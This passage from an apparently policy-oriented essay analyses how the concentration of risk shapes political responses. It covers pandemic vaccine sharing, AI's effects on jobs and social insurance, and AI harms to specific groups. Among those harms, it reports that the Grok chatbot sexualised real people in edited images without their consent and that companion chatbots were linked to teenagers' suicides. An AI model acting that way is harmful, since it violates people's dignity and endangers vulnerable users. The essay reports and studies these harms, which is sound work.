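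On paper, rich countries had a strong selfish reason to help poorer ones. A study commissioned by the International Chamber of Commerce estimated in January 2021 that unequal vaccination could cost the world economy up to $9.2 trillion, with as much as half of the loss falling on rich countries. The wider international programme for Covid-19 vaccines, tests and treatments was then short of about $27 billion. Even one hundredth of the rich countries' maximum loss, about $46 billion, would have exceeded that gap. But each country had a reason to let others pay, and more money couldn't quickly increase the supply of doses. Once voters in rich countries had vaccines that protected them well against severe illness, they also had less to fear from infections abroad.

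### The Pandemic Agreement

After Covid-19, governments tried to agree on rules for sharing vaccines before the next pandemic. Countries do not know where it will start, but they know which of them have vaccine factories. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. The United States, which had announced that it was leaving WHO, did not take part in the final talks.

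The agreement leaves its central bargain to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. A fifth of the roughly 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine that manufacturers produced in 2021 is about 2.2 billion, slightly more than COVAX's target. The annex would have ended COVAX's shortage if every manufacturer had taken part and delivered on time.

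This arrangement gives poorer countries something to trade. In the earlier voting example, an exposed person with only 2 to spend could not buy the majority's support without something else to offer. Poorer countries could offer pathogen samples. Indonesia used its samples as leverage in 2007, when it withheld bird flu samples because it feared it could not afford the vaccines companies made from them. Four years later, WHO's members agreed on a system for sharing influenza viruses and vaccines.

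The value of the samples is now in dispute. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine makers began work from it without waiting for a sample. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that Pakistan, speaking for its region, rejected the argument that manufacturers can get sequences anyway. It said that finding data somewhere is not the same as having lawful, traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster if they can see what they will get in return. The Africa Group proposed that pathogen materials and data stay with countries or regions, and that manufacturers sign a contract to share benefits before getting access. Indonesia told the meeting that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

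Negotiators have worked on the annex since July 2025 and missed their original deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. In September 2026 they were still discussing what countries must do when they detect a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes slow progress without consensus and reports that delegations saw no reason to rush. After two more weeks of talks in November, the co-chair, Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments now aim to finish by the assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

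Countries can't begin ratifying the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them must ratify it before it takes effect. If another pandemic begins before then, whether from an animal, a laboratory accident or someone who has used AI to design a pathogen, poorer countries will again have to rely on whatever doses richer ones choose to give or sell.

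## Job losses from AI

Most workers are uncertain about how AI will affect their jobs. Research on social insurance programmes, such as unemployment benefits and public pensions, suggests that this kind of uncertainty can make people more willing to protect one another. It also suggests that support for these programmes depends on whether the people at risk are already poor.

### Risk, income and the welfare state

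Rehm, Hacker and Schlesinger (2012), in *Insecure Alliances*, argued that welfare programmes have broader support when the people with low incomes and the people at high risk are mostly different people. Suppose that four of the ten people in the earlier example have low incomes, four have insecure jobs, and only these people support unemployment benefits. If the same four people are in both groups, benefits lose a vote by six to four. If nobody is in both, benefits win by eight to two, although the number of insecure jobs is the same.

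Rehm and colleagues compared how closely unemployment risk followed low income, and how people felt about unemployment benefits, in the United States and 13 other countries. They also compared policy areas within the United States, because some misfortunes fall mainly on poor people and others also affect people with much higher incomes. In both comparisons, support was broader and opinion less polarised where risk was less closely tied to low income. *Support for welfare depends on how secure we feel on our rung* (2012), a summary of the research, gives the example of a widespread recession, when the threat of unemployment spreads to better-off people and support for welfare tends to rise too.

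Fourteen countries are too few to rule out other explanations. Countries where well-paid people also fear unemployment may have stronger unions or different political parties. Welfare states can change who is insecure, for example by making it expensive to dismiss experienced staff. Comparing policy areas within one country avoids these problems, but Americans may prefer one programme to another because they think sick people deserve help more than unemployed people do. The research also measured opinions, which governments don't always follow.

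Dryzek and Goodin (1986), in *Risk-Sharing and Social Justice*, emphasised uncertainty instead. They traced the growth of welfare states after 1945 to the dangers people had shared during the Second World War. A bomb could destroy a banker's house as easily as a clerk's, so both had a reason to want the state to help whoever was hit. The ten people were in a similar position when they voted before drawing lots. Dryzek and Goodin compared countries with different amounts of wartime uncertainty and studied Britain in more detail.

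But the war also gave governments more tax revenue and administrative power, and Britain elected a Labour government in 1945 that wanted a welfare state anyway. Bombs fell most heavily on the poor districts around London's docks, so the danger was less equal than people remembered. Sweden stayed neutral and still built one of the world's most generous welfare states. The United States created Social Security in peacetime, in 1935, although by then many middle-class families had learned from the Depression that they could lose their jobs and savings too.

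If these researchers are right, AI could increase support for social insurance by threatening both well-paid and poor workers, or by leaving most people unsure whether it will affect them.

### How researchers measure exposure to AI

Economists call an occupation "exposed" to AI if AI can do many of its tasks or speed them up. So far, we have used "exposure" to mean the loss a person expects. The two can be very different, because a worker who gets more done with AI may end up better paid. "Task exposure" is a clearer name for the economists' measure.

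Most indices of exposure to AI start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks involved in about 800 occupations. Eloundou and colleagues gave each task a score of 1 if a large language model could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then checked which of these tasks people were using Claude for at work. In their index, a task counts fully if Claude does it automatically and half if Claude only helps a person do it. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

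Suppose a clerk spends 50 percent of the week entering data, which Claude now does automatically, 30 percent writing letters with Claude's help, and 20 percent meeting customers. The clerk's task exposure is 65 percent, because automated work counts in full, assisted work counts half, and the meetings count zero. Computer programmers scored highest in Anthropic's index, at 75 percent, and data entry workers scored 67 percent. Thirty percent of American workers scored zero, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

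Actual use of AI was far below what was theoretically possible. Language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Anthropic's index of actual use covered only 33 percent. Legal rules, old software and the need for a human to check the work can hold back use. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but the Anthropic researchers had never seen Claude do it. Models have improved a great deal since researchers collected these figures, so the gap has probably narrowed.

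Task exposure is also a poor guide to how many jobs will disappear. Suppose AI lets a translator finish a page in half the time, and the price of translation falls by half. If customers then order three times as many pages, agencies will need 50 percent more translator hours. If they order only one and a half times as many, agencies will need 25 percent fewer. Some economists also argue that AI may have little effect on employment in an occupation until it can do part of every task, because the tasks left to people can slow down the rest.

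Past predictions of job losses also give reason for caution. According to the Anthropic researchers, a well-known study judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring, but most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later. The researchers' own index is only weakly related to job growth, and the growth figures are themselves US government forecasts. For every ten percentage points of additional task exposure, an occupation's forecast growth over the next ten years is 0.6 points lower.

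### Who has the most exposed jobs

Earlier waves of automation mostly replaced routine work, such as assembly and bookkeeping. Generative AI exposes more highly paid and educated workers. Anthropic researchers compared the quarter of American workers whose tasks were most exposed to AI with the 30 percent whose tasks had no exposure. The most exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average and were nearly four times as likely to have a graduate degree. They were also older, and 16 percentage points more likely to be women.

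The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, found a similar difference between men's and women's work worldwide, which was widest in the jobs that AI could most easily automate, many of them clerical. In an earlier ILO index, built with the Polish research institute NASK from nearly 30,000 job descriptions, 9.6 percent of women's jobs in high-income countries were in the highest-risk group, nearly three times the share for men, according to UN News (2025). The index's creators still thought AI would change most jobs more than it replaced them.

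| Estimate | What it counts | More exposed | Less exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Occupations exposed to generative AI | Female-dominated: 29% | Male-dominated: 16% |
| ILO | Occupations in the highest-risk groups | Female-dominated: 16% | Male-dominated: 3% |
| ILO | Jobs exposed to generative AI | High-income countries: 41% | Low-income countries: 11% |
| World Bank | Jobs at risk of automation | High-income countries: 14.2% | Low- and middle-income countries: 4.5% |

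The ILO and the World Bank both found that workers in richer countries are more exposed to AI. The ILO's figure for rich countries is almost three times the World Bank's because it includes jobs that AI may only change. The World Bank also estimated that AI could make 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries more productive if those countries have reliable electricity and internet access, close to the 18.7 percent in rich countries. The ILO's figures for countries come from a release on the site eTrade for all, and the World Bank's come from *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows* (Kitson, 2026).

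Some groups are more exposed than the averages suggest. According to the ILO, AI could affect more than 40 percent of women's jobs in the Philippines, where many people work in call centres for foreign companies. Workers at an American bank's call centre in Manila cannot vote in the United States and have no say in whether the bank replaces them with an AI system. Across Southeast Asia, AI could reshape nearly one job in four, according to Eco-Business' *Women, young workers to be hardest hit by AI disruption in Asean*.

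### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper first came out in August 2025 and now includes newer data.

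One study found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in its sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Employment in the fifth of jobs whose tasks are most exposed to AI rose by about 4 percent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had also grown by 10 percent (89 percent of its 2022 level instead of 110 percent). This gap was 15 percent in the data up to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

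Employment fell mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Employment fell only in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as a helper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn from experience, which would put new graduates at a disadvantage. In July 2026 the project published its first figures by sex, and Fortune (2026) reported that entry-level employment had grown more slowly for women than for men.

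Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France had similarly fallen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks are highly exposed to AI. But fewer people were also leaving permanent jobs, and companies that used AI heavily had about as many staff as other companies. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research describes other studies that found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

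### How much of this is AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as an early warning and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Their estimates are weakest when they account for education. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After allowing for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the difference was about 9 points and could more easily be due to chance. Something else may have reduced demand for graduates, or AI may have done so by replacing what they learned at college. If AI did, allowing for education would hide part of its effect.

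Higher interest rates are a weaker explanation. Allowing for them barely changed the estimate, and the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested the same idea using government data and found that the gap remained after leaving out the fifth of occupations most sensitive to interest rates, though it was less certain in one of the two datasets. Sorting occupations by interest-rate sensitivity instead of task exposure produced no clear decline.

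Demand for exposed and less exposed workers had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. By November 2022, exposed jobs had returned to roughly their earlier relative position, so their later fall was probably more than a correction. The ADP firms are larger than average, and the gap between exposed and less exposed workers is wider at these firms than in national surveys.

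Unemployment figures look more reassuring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined the summer of 2026, because unemployment among new graduates is always highest from June to August and this was perhaps the first year when employers used AI widely enough to affect it. It found no jump in new graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when the count included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate. The Anthropic researchers also found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though young people's chances of starting an exposed job had fallen by about 14 percent, a barely statistically significant result.

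Both findings can be true. In the ADP sample, total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, because employment in jobs less exposed to AI had grown. A graduate who can't find a job as a programmer may take one in a hotel. That graduate would be employed, but might earn less for years and never get the experience that leads to senior programming jobs.

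AI may also be reducing pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found slower real wage growth in occupations where people use AI heavily, but no effect on employment. They estimate that the slowdown costs 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes in employment but not in basic pay. The two studies may describe different parts of the economy, because Edlich and Slok's data covered 321 occupations and ended in 2025, while the ADP sample used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues leaves out part-time workers and most small firms.

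The state of the economy makes this evidence harder to interpret. Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5 percent) fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. Interest rates and the end of a hiring boom could explain part of this shortfall. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs overall in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 92,000. A downturn would reduce hiring of young people with or without AI.

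Few workers report losing a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. The 3 percent figure represents only about 38 people, and the survey can't count people who missed out on jobs that were never advertised. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also surveyed employers and workers in 14 countries in 2026. In its report, *The employment impact of AI*, few firms said that AI had played a major part in cutting staff, and the risk appeared greater for early-career and low-skilled workers.

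### Will professionals join a coalition?

A threat to well-paid workers could broaden support for social insurance, as Rehm and colleagues would predict. In the formula that weights each person's exposure by their influence, such a threat would make exposure and influence positively correlated, because a lawyer or a software engineer is more likely than a warehouse worker to vote, donate to a politician or know someone in government.

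Task exposure is a poor guide to who is being harmed. Edlich and Slok found that wage growth slowed most among the lowest earners, and they found no significant effect on top earners. In the payroll data, jobs for experienced workers were flat or growing where people use AI to help with their work. The OECD's surveys also point to low-skilled workers and beginners. If that pattern lasts, senior professionals will have high task exposure but little risk, and the harm will fall mostly on people with less income or experience. Rehm and colleagues expect support for the welfare state to be narrow in that situation.

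Young graduates differ from most disadvantaged groups because many come from well-off families. Young people vote less than older people and most have no union, but their parents may have considerable influence. Parents might support programmes for new workers for the sake of their children, just as people accepted Covid restrictions partly to protect their own parents and grandparents. But they could instead pay for another degree or use their contacts to find their child a job, which would help only their own family.

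Women also have less influence over automation than their task exposure would suggest. Seo and Chung point out in *When AI Met Gender* that women are only a small part of the AI workforce, so they have little say in which tasks are automated.

Even professionals who feel threatened may not want a larger welfare state, and could instead ask for rules that protect their own occupation. OpenAI's *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* lists licensing systems among the factors that determine whether and how AI changes work in areas such as health care, education and justice. A law that lets only licensed people sign prescriptions or represent clients in court protects jobs however good the software becomes.

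This would weaken the coalition. Suppose again that four of the ten people are poor and another four are well paid but have insecure jobs. Unemployment benefits then win by eight votes to two. If two of the insecure people obtain licences that make their jobs safe, and then vote with the other well-paid people, benefits still win by six to four. If all four do so, benefits lose by six to four. Licences protect their holders like the shields in the earlier example, but the rest of the community may have to pay for them through higher prices.

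### What threatened workers ask for

Surveys from before ChatGPT support both possibilities. Thewissen and Rueda analysed European surveys from 2002 to 2012 and found that people whose jobs were easier to automate wanted more income redistribution. The effect was stronger among people with higher incomes, who had more to lose and whose support a coalition across classes would need.

Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found that Spanish workers who worried about technology were more likely to want the government to slow technological change, but not clearly more likely to want compensation such as better unemployment benefits. In an American experiment by Baobao Zhang, telling people about the threat of automation did not change their views on policy. If professionals react to AI as the Spanish workers did to older technology, they will ask for limits on its use in their own field before they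 ask for higher taxes to help everyone.

The older studies mostly measured the risk to routine work, and people may respond differently when the threatened jobs need a degree. People also seem to worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In 2025 Pew Research Center surveys, 64 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, but only 32 percent of workers thought AI at work would mean fewer opportunities for themselves. The questions differed, so the gap is only approximate. The OECD found in 2026 that many workers still worried about job security, although most employers did not expect AI to reduce their staff soon.

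This difference could raise or lower support for protection. Someone who expects only other people to lose their jobs has little selfish reason to pay for benefits. But most people can't be sure, and those who think they have a one in three chance of losing their job have a reason to want insurance. A useful survey would ask the same people how likely they are to lose their job to AI, how likely others in their occupation are, and how much tax they would pay for income support, retraining or stricter rules. It would then repeat the questions as people's expectations about their own jobs changed.

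### What workers have won so far

American creative workers won some of the earliest protections against AI. Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and actors for 118 days. The writers' contract barred studios from treating AI as a writer or making writers use it. The actors' contract required studios to get consent and pay performers before using digital replicas of them. Video game performers won similar terms in 2025 after a strike of nearly a year. Tennessee, home of the country music industry, passed a law in 2024 that protects singers' voices from unauthorised copying by AI.

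These groups fit Olson's theory well. Their members know they are exposed and already had unions that could stop production. Studios also depended on them at the time, which gave them bargaining power that customer service agents rarely have. Only about one in ten American employees belonged to a union in 2024.

| Group | Outcome | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters | Contract limits how studios can use AI (2023) | Union members |
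| Actors | Consent and payment for digital replicas (2023) | Union members |
| Dockworkers on the US east and Gulf coasts | Contract bars fully automated equipment (2025) | Union members |
| Therapists in Illinois | State law bars AI from providing therapy (2025) | Licensed therapists, and perhaps patients |
| Truck drivers in California | Governor vetoed a rule requiring a human in self-driving heavy trucks (2024) | Nobody |
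| All employees in California | Governor vetoed limits on firing people by algorithm (2025) | Nobody |

The table contains selected well-known cases, so the pattern may be partly due to chance. The organised groups in the first three rows won protection through contracts, which required their employers' agreement. The truck drivers also had a powerful union, the Teamsters, but they needed a law that technology companies opposed. In Wilson's terms, this is interest-group politics, where both sides are organised, so being organised does not guarantee success. The limits on firing by algorithm would have helped millions of workers a little each, so most had little reason to campaign.

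It is hard to tell whether the Illinois law mainly protects patients or therapists. It shields therapists from competition but still lets them use AI for paperwork, so they keep most of the technology's benefits. However, a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a suicidal person does real harm, and patients may welcome the rule. A professional body has a reason to emphasise the danger to the public in either case, so its argument is weak evidence of whom the law mainly protects.

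Most of these agreements protect people who already have jobs. Since the payroll evidence points to a lack of hiring, they may miss the workers in most danger. They could also make things worse for those workers, because a company that can't replace its existing staff has more reason to save money by not hiring. The writers' contract is a partial exception because it also set minimum numbers of writers for many television shows, which keeps jobs open for newcomers.

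Governments have done less to help people after they lose work. In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for retraining and extra benefits for workers who lost jobs because of foreign trade, but it did not cover those who lost jobs to machines, and Congress let it lapse in 2022. A similar programme for AI would have to determine which job losses AI had caused, which even economists with payroll records for millions of people can't do with confidence. In 2025, New York State began asking companies announcing mass layoffs whether AI or other automation was a reason, but the answers won't include people whom a company decided not to hire.

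Help that doesn't depend on why someone is out of work would avoid this problem. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, argues that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments for lost jobs. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Someone who never got a first job could apply for one of these without showing that AI was responsible.

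## AI harms that already fall on particular groups

Economists struggle to tell which workers have lost jobs because of AI, but the victims of some other AI harms are easier to identify. They include women and girls depicted in sexual deepfakes, teenagers who confide in companion chatbots, people who live beside data centres, and poor people whom governments wrongly accuse of owing money because of errors by automated systems. Each of these harms falls mostly on a minority, but governments responded to some within about a year and left others unaddressed for much longer.

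### Sexual deepfakes

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X and can edit the photographs they post. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok produced an image. Grok sexualised a real person without their consent in about 3 percent of them, often by making the person's clothes more revealing. About 81 percent of the people targeted looked female, and 23 percent were private individuals. An AI model did much of the sorting, and people checked its work.

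UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in one year, based on household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. The evidence on gender is less clear for image-based abuse in general. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) describes earlier studies as divided on whether men or women experience more of it. In the three-country survey described earlier, more men than women reported AI-made abuse or threats.

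Journalists first reported on deepfake pornography in December 2017. Virginia extended its law on non-consensual nude images to cover fakes in July 2019, and several other states followed. Congress took much longer. Senators unveiled the Take It Down Act on 18 June 2024 (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*), after fake nudes of schoolgirls in New Jersey and Texas and of the singer Taylor Swift had made national news. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

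The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or fake. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request (Federal Trade Commission [FTC], 2026). On 20 May, the FTC warned 12 nudifier sites that they appeared to be breaking the law and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act by early December.

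James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, received 15 years in prison in September 2026 (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). He had also admitted to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Act allows at most two years in prison for publishing a fake image of an adult and three for one of a child, so the other crimes probably account for most of the sentence.

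*EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes after Grok gained its image-editing feature in late December 2025. Existing EU law dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, as breaches of privacy and transparency rules (Euronews, 2026), and set no deadline for removing them, according to Shultz and colleagues. The European Parliament then approved a ban on nudifiers in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), which took effect on 2 December. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

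On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites still worked in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) tested ten sites for *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, using a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. None refused the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. Most relied on users ticking a box to say they had consent. One large site, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have shut down, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026), and the Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of such tools. Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban, according to its Green party (Grüne, 2026). Regulators had known the date for months, though one day is too short to judge a law.

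### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. In a 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, 72 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used one and about half had used them regularly. Nobody knows how many of these teenagers come to harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure covers all ages, and many of these people would have had the same thoughts without a chatbot.

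The danger that chatbots can pose to children became widely known in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Italy's data protection authority had already used general privacy law in February 2023 to stop the companion app Replika from using Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children. New York's rules on companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025, were among the first written specifically for them.

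California's law, SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. For these users, it must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Companies don't have to send the state their first annual reports on suicide prevention until July 2027, so it will be some time before anyone can judge how well the law works.

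Lawsuits may have changed companies' behaviour before legislation did. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, before California's law took effect. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several families' cases, including Garcia's. But Character.AI might have restricted minors' access because it expected new laws, and the restriction protects minors only if the company can identify them.

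### Noise, pollution and power costs near data centres

People who live near data centres put up with noise from cooling fans and sometimes exhaust from generators or gas turbines. In 2024, auditors for Virginia's legislature found that about a third of the state's data centres stood near homes. Electricity customers who live far from any data centre may also pay higher bills, because grids need more power stations and lines to supply the centres.

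This second burden became national news in July 2024. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions to pay power stations to be available when needed. Prices in that month's auction were about nine times as high as the year before, and the grid's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres, including some not yet built. That comes to about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it.

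A year later, Ohio's utilities commission ordered new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Virginia approved similar rules in November 2025, to start in 2027. These orders protect other customers from paying for power lines that data centres turn out not to need, but they don't address noise.

Neighbours of proposed data centres have opposed them through local councils and the courts. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a project near its drinking-water wells. That month, Tucson's council unanimously rejected a large project, and a judge in Prince William County, Virginia, cancelled the rezoning of about 2,100 acres for data centres. Homeowners had sued because the county had not given proper public notice. The research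 project Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, though developers may have had other reasons for some of the delays. In early 2026 legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed statewide pauses on new data centres.

In 2024 xAI began running gas turbines in Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood of Memphis, to power a data centre. It had no air pollution permits, arguing that temporary turbines did not need them. Campaigners counted as many as 35 turbines. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15, and xAI later installed more across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue over both sites.

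Europe had some of these disputes earlier. Amsterdam paused construction of new data centres in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped connecting new ones around Dublin a few years later. Both decisions show that governments can halt construction quickly when land or electricity runs short, though neither was a response to AI.

### Wrongful decisions about benefits

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a simple formula to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. The formula spread the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so this person seemed to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they had truthfully reported earning nothing. The government then billed them and expected them to prove that they did not owe the money.

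Under the scheme, the government wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from more than 433,000 people. Newspapers were publishing many of their stories by January 2017, but the government relied on the formula until November 2019, shortly before a court declared one of the debts unlawful. The government later agreed to refund people and pay compensation.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay everything they had received. It chose some of them for checks using a risk model that included Dutch citizenship as a factor. Two members of parliament and a few journalists pursued the matter for years, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The data protection regulator then fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Michigan had a similar failure between 2013 and 2015, when a computer system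 accused unemployed people of fraud. A review of about 22,000 of its automatic findings concluded that 93 percent were wrong.

Software was only part of the problem in these cases. Robodebt used arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand, and Dutch officials also applied a law that punished small mistakes severely. But these cases are the best evidence of how governments react when automated decisions hurt poor people.

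Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has given Europeans a right not to be subject to important decisions made only by a machine, with some exceptions. But officials can sometimes avoid this rule by having a person sign off on the machine's recommendation. The EU's AI Act goes further and classifies systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, so agencies and suppliers will have to test them, keep records and provide human oversight. The amending law that banned nudifiers postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

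### Which harms drew action

The table scores each harm from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on four features that might affect how quickly governments act. The scores are rough judgements. The last column gives the number of months from wide publicity to one of the first binding measures against the harm. These measures are Virginia's 2019 law on deepfakes, New York's rules on chatbots, Ohio's order on data centres and, for benefits, the end of Robodebt's formula.

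| Harm | How concentrated it is | Victims' means and allies | How easily someone can be blamed | Whether others feel at risk | Months to a measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Chatbot harms to minors | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Data centres | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Wrongful benefit decisions | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 34 |

Deepfakes and wrongful benefit decisions both fall heavily on particular groups, but a measure against wrongful benefit decisions took nearly twice as long, so how concentrated a harm is does not explain how quickly it is addressed. Victims of deepfakes include celebrities and legislators. NewsIreland.EU reports that Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and a past target, criticised weak enforcement of the EU ban, comparing it to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Benefit claimants in Australia had help from lawyers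 and campaigners, but few politicians had received a debt letter themselves.

Many people who have not been victims also worry about deepfakes. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a survey of British adults, found that women were more than twice as likely as men to say they feared becoming a target of deepfake pornography. UNICEF found that up to two-thirds of children in some countries worried about it. The FTC's chairman promoted the Take It Down Act by saying that "anyone can be targeted". Parents can imagine their own child confiding in a chatbot, and higher electricity bills affect people who live far from any data centre. Most voters, however, do not expect to depend on benefits.

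This pattern best fits the view that the response to a harm depends on who is exposed and whether the harm spreads. The view that unequal exposure produces more action explains some of the deepfake laws, since a few victims campaigned hard for them. But it does not explain why Robodebt did not end quickly, since some claimants faced bills for thousands of dollars. These claimants had a great deal at stake but little money or influence.

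The local action against data centres also fits the voting argument. A project that affects a tiny minority of Americans may affect most people in one town, and the town decides whether to allow it. Moving a decision from the national government to a town can therefore make an unequal risk nearly uniform among the people voting, which gives the majority a reason to act. Local control didn't help Boxtown, because its residents are a small part of Memphis and Shelby County, and many people elsewhere in the county could gain from xAI's taxes and jobs without breathing the exhaust.

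The EU's amending law offers the most direct comparison, because the same legislators considered two concentrated harms at the same time. They banned nudifiers within a year of the Grok scandal but postponed protection for benefit claimants by 16 months. The victims' influence could explain the difference, but so could practical problems. Banning one kind of app is much simpler than applying the high-risk rules, which also cover employers, banks and schools. Many of these wanted more time, and the technical standards that companies and agencies needed to comply with the rules were late.

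### How far to trust the pattern

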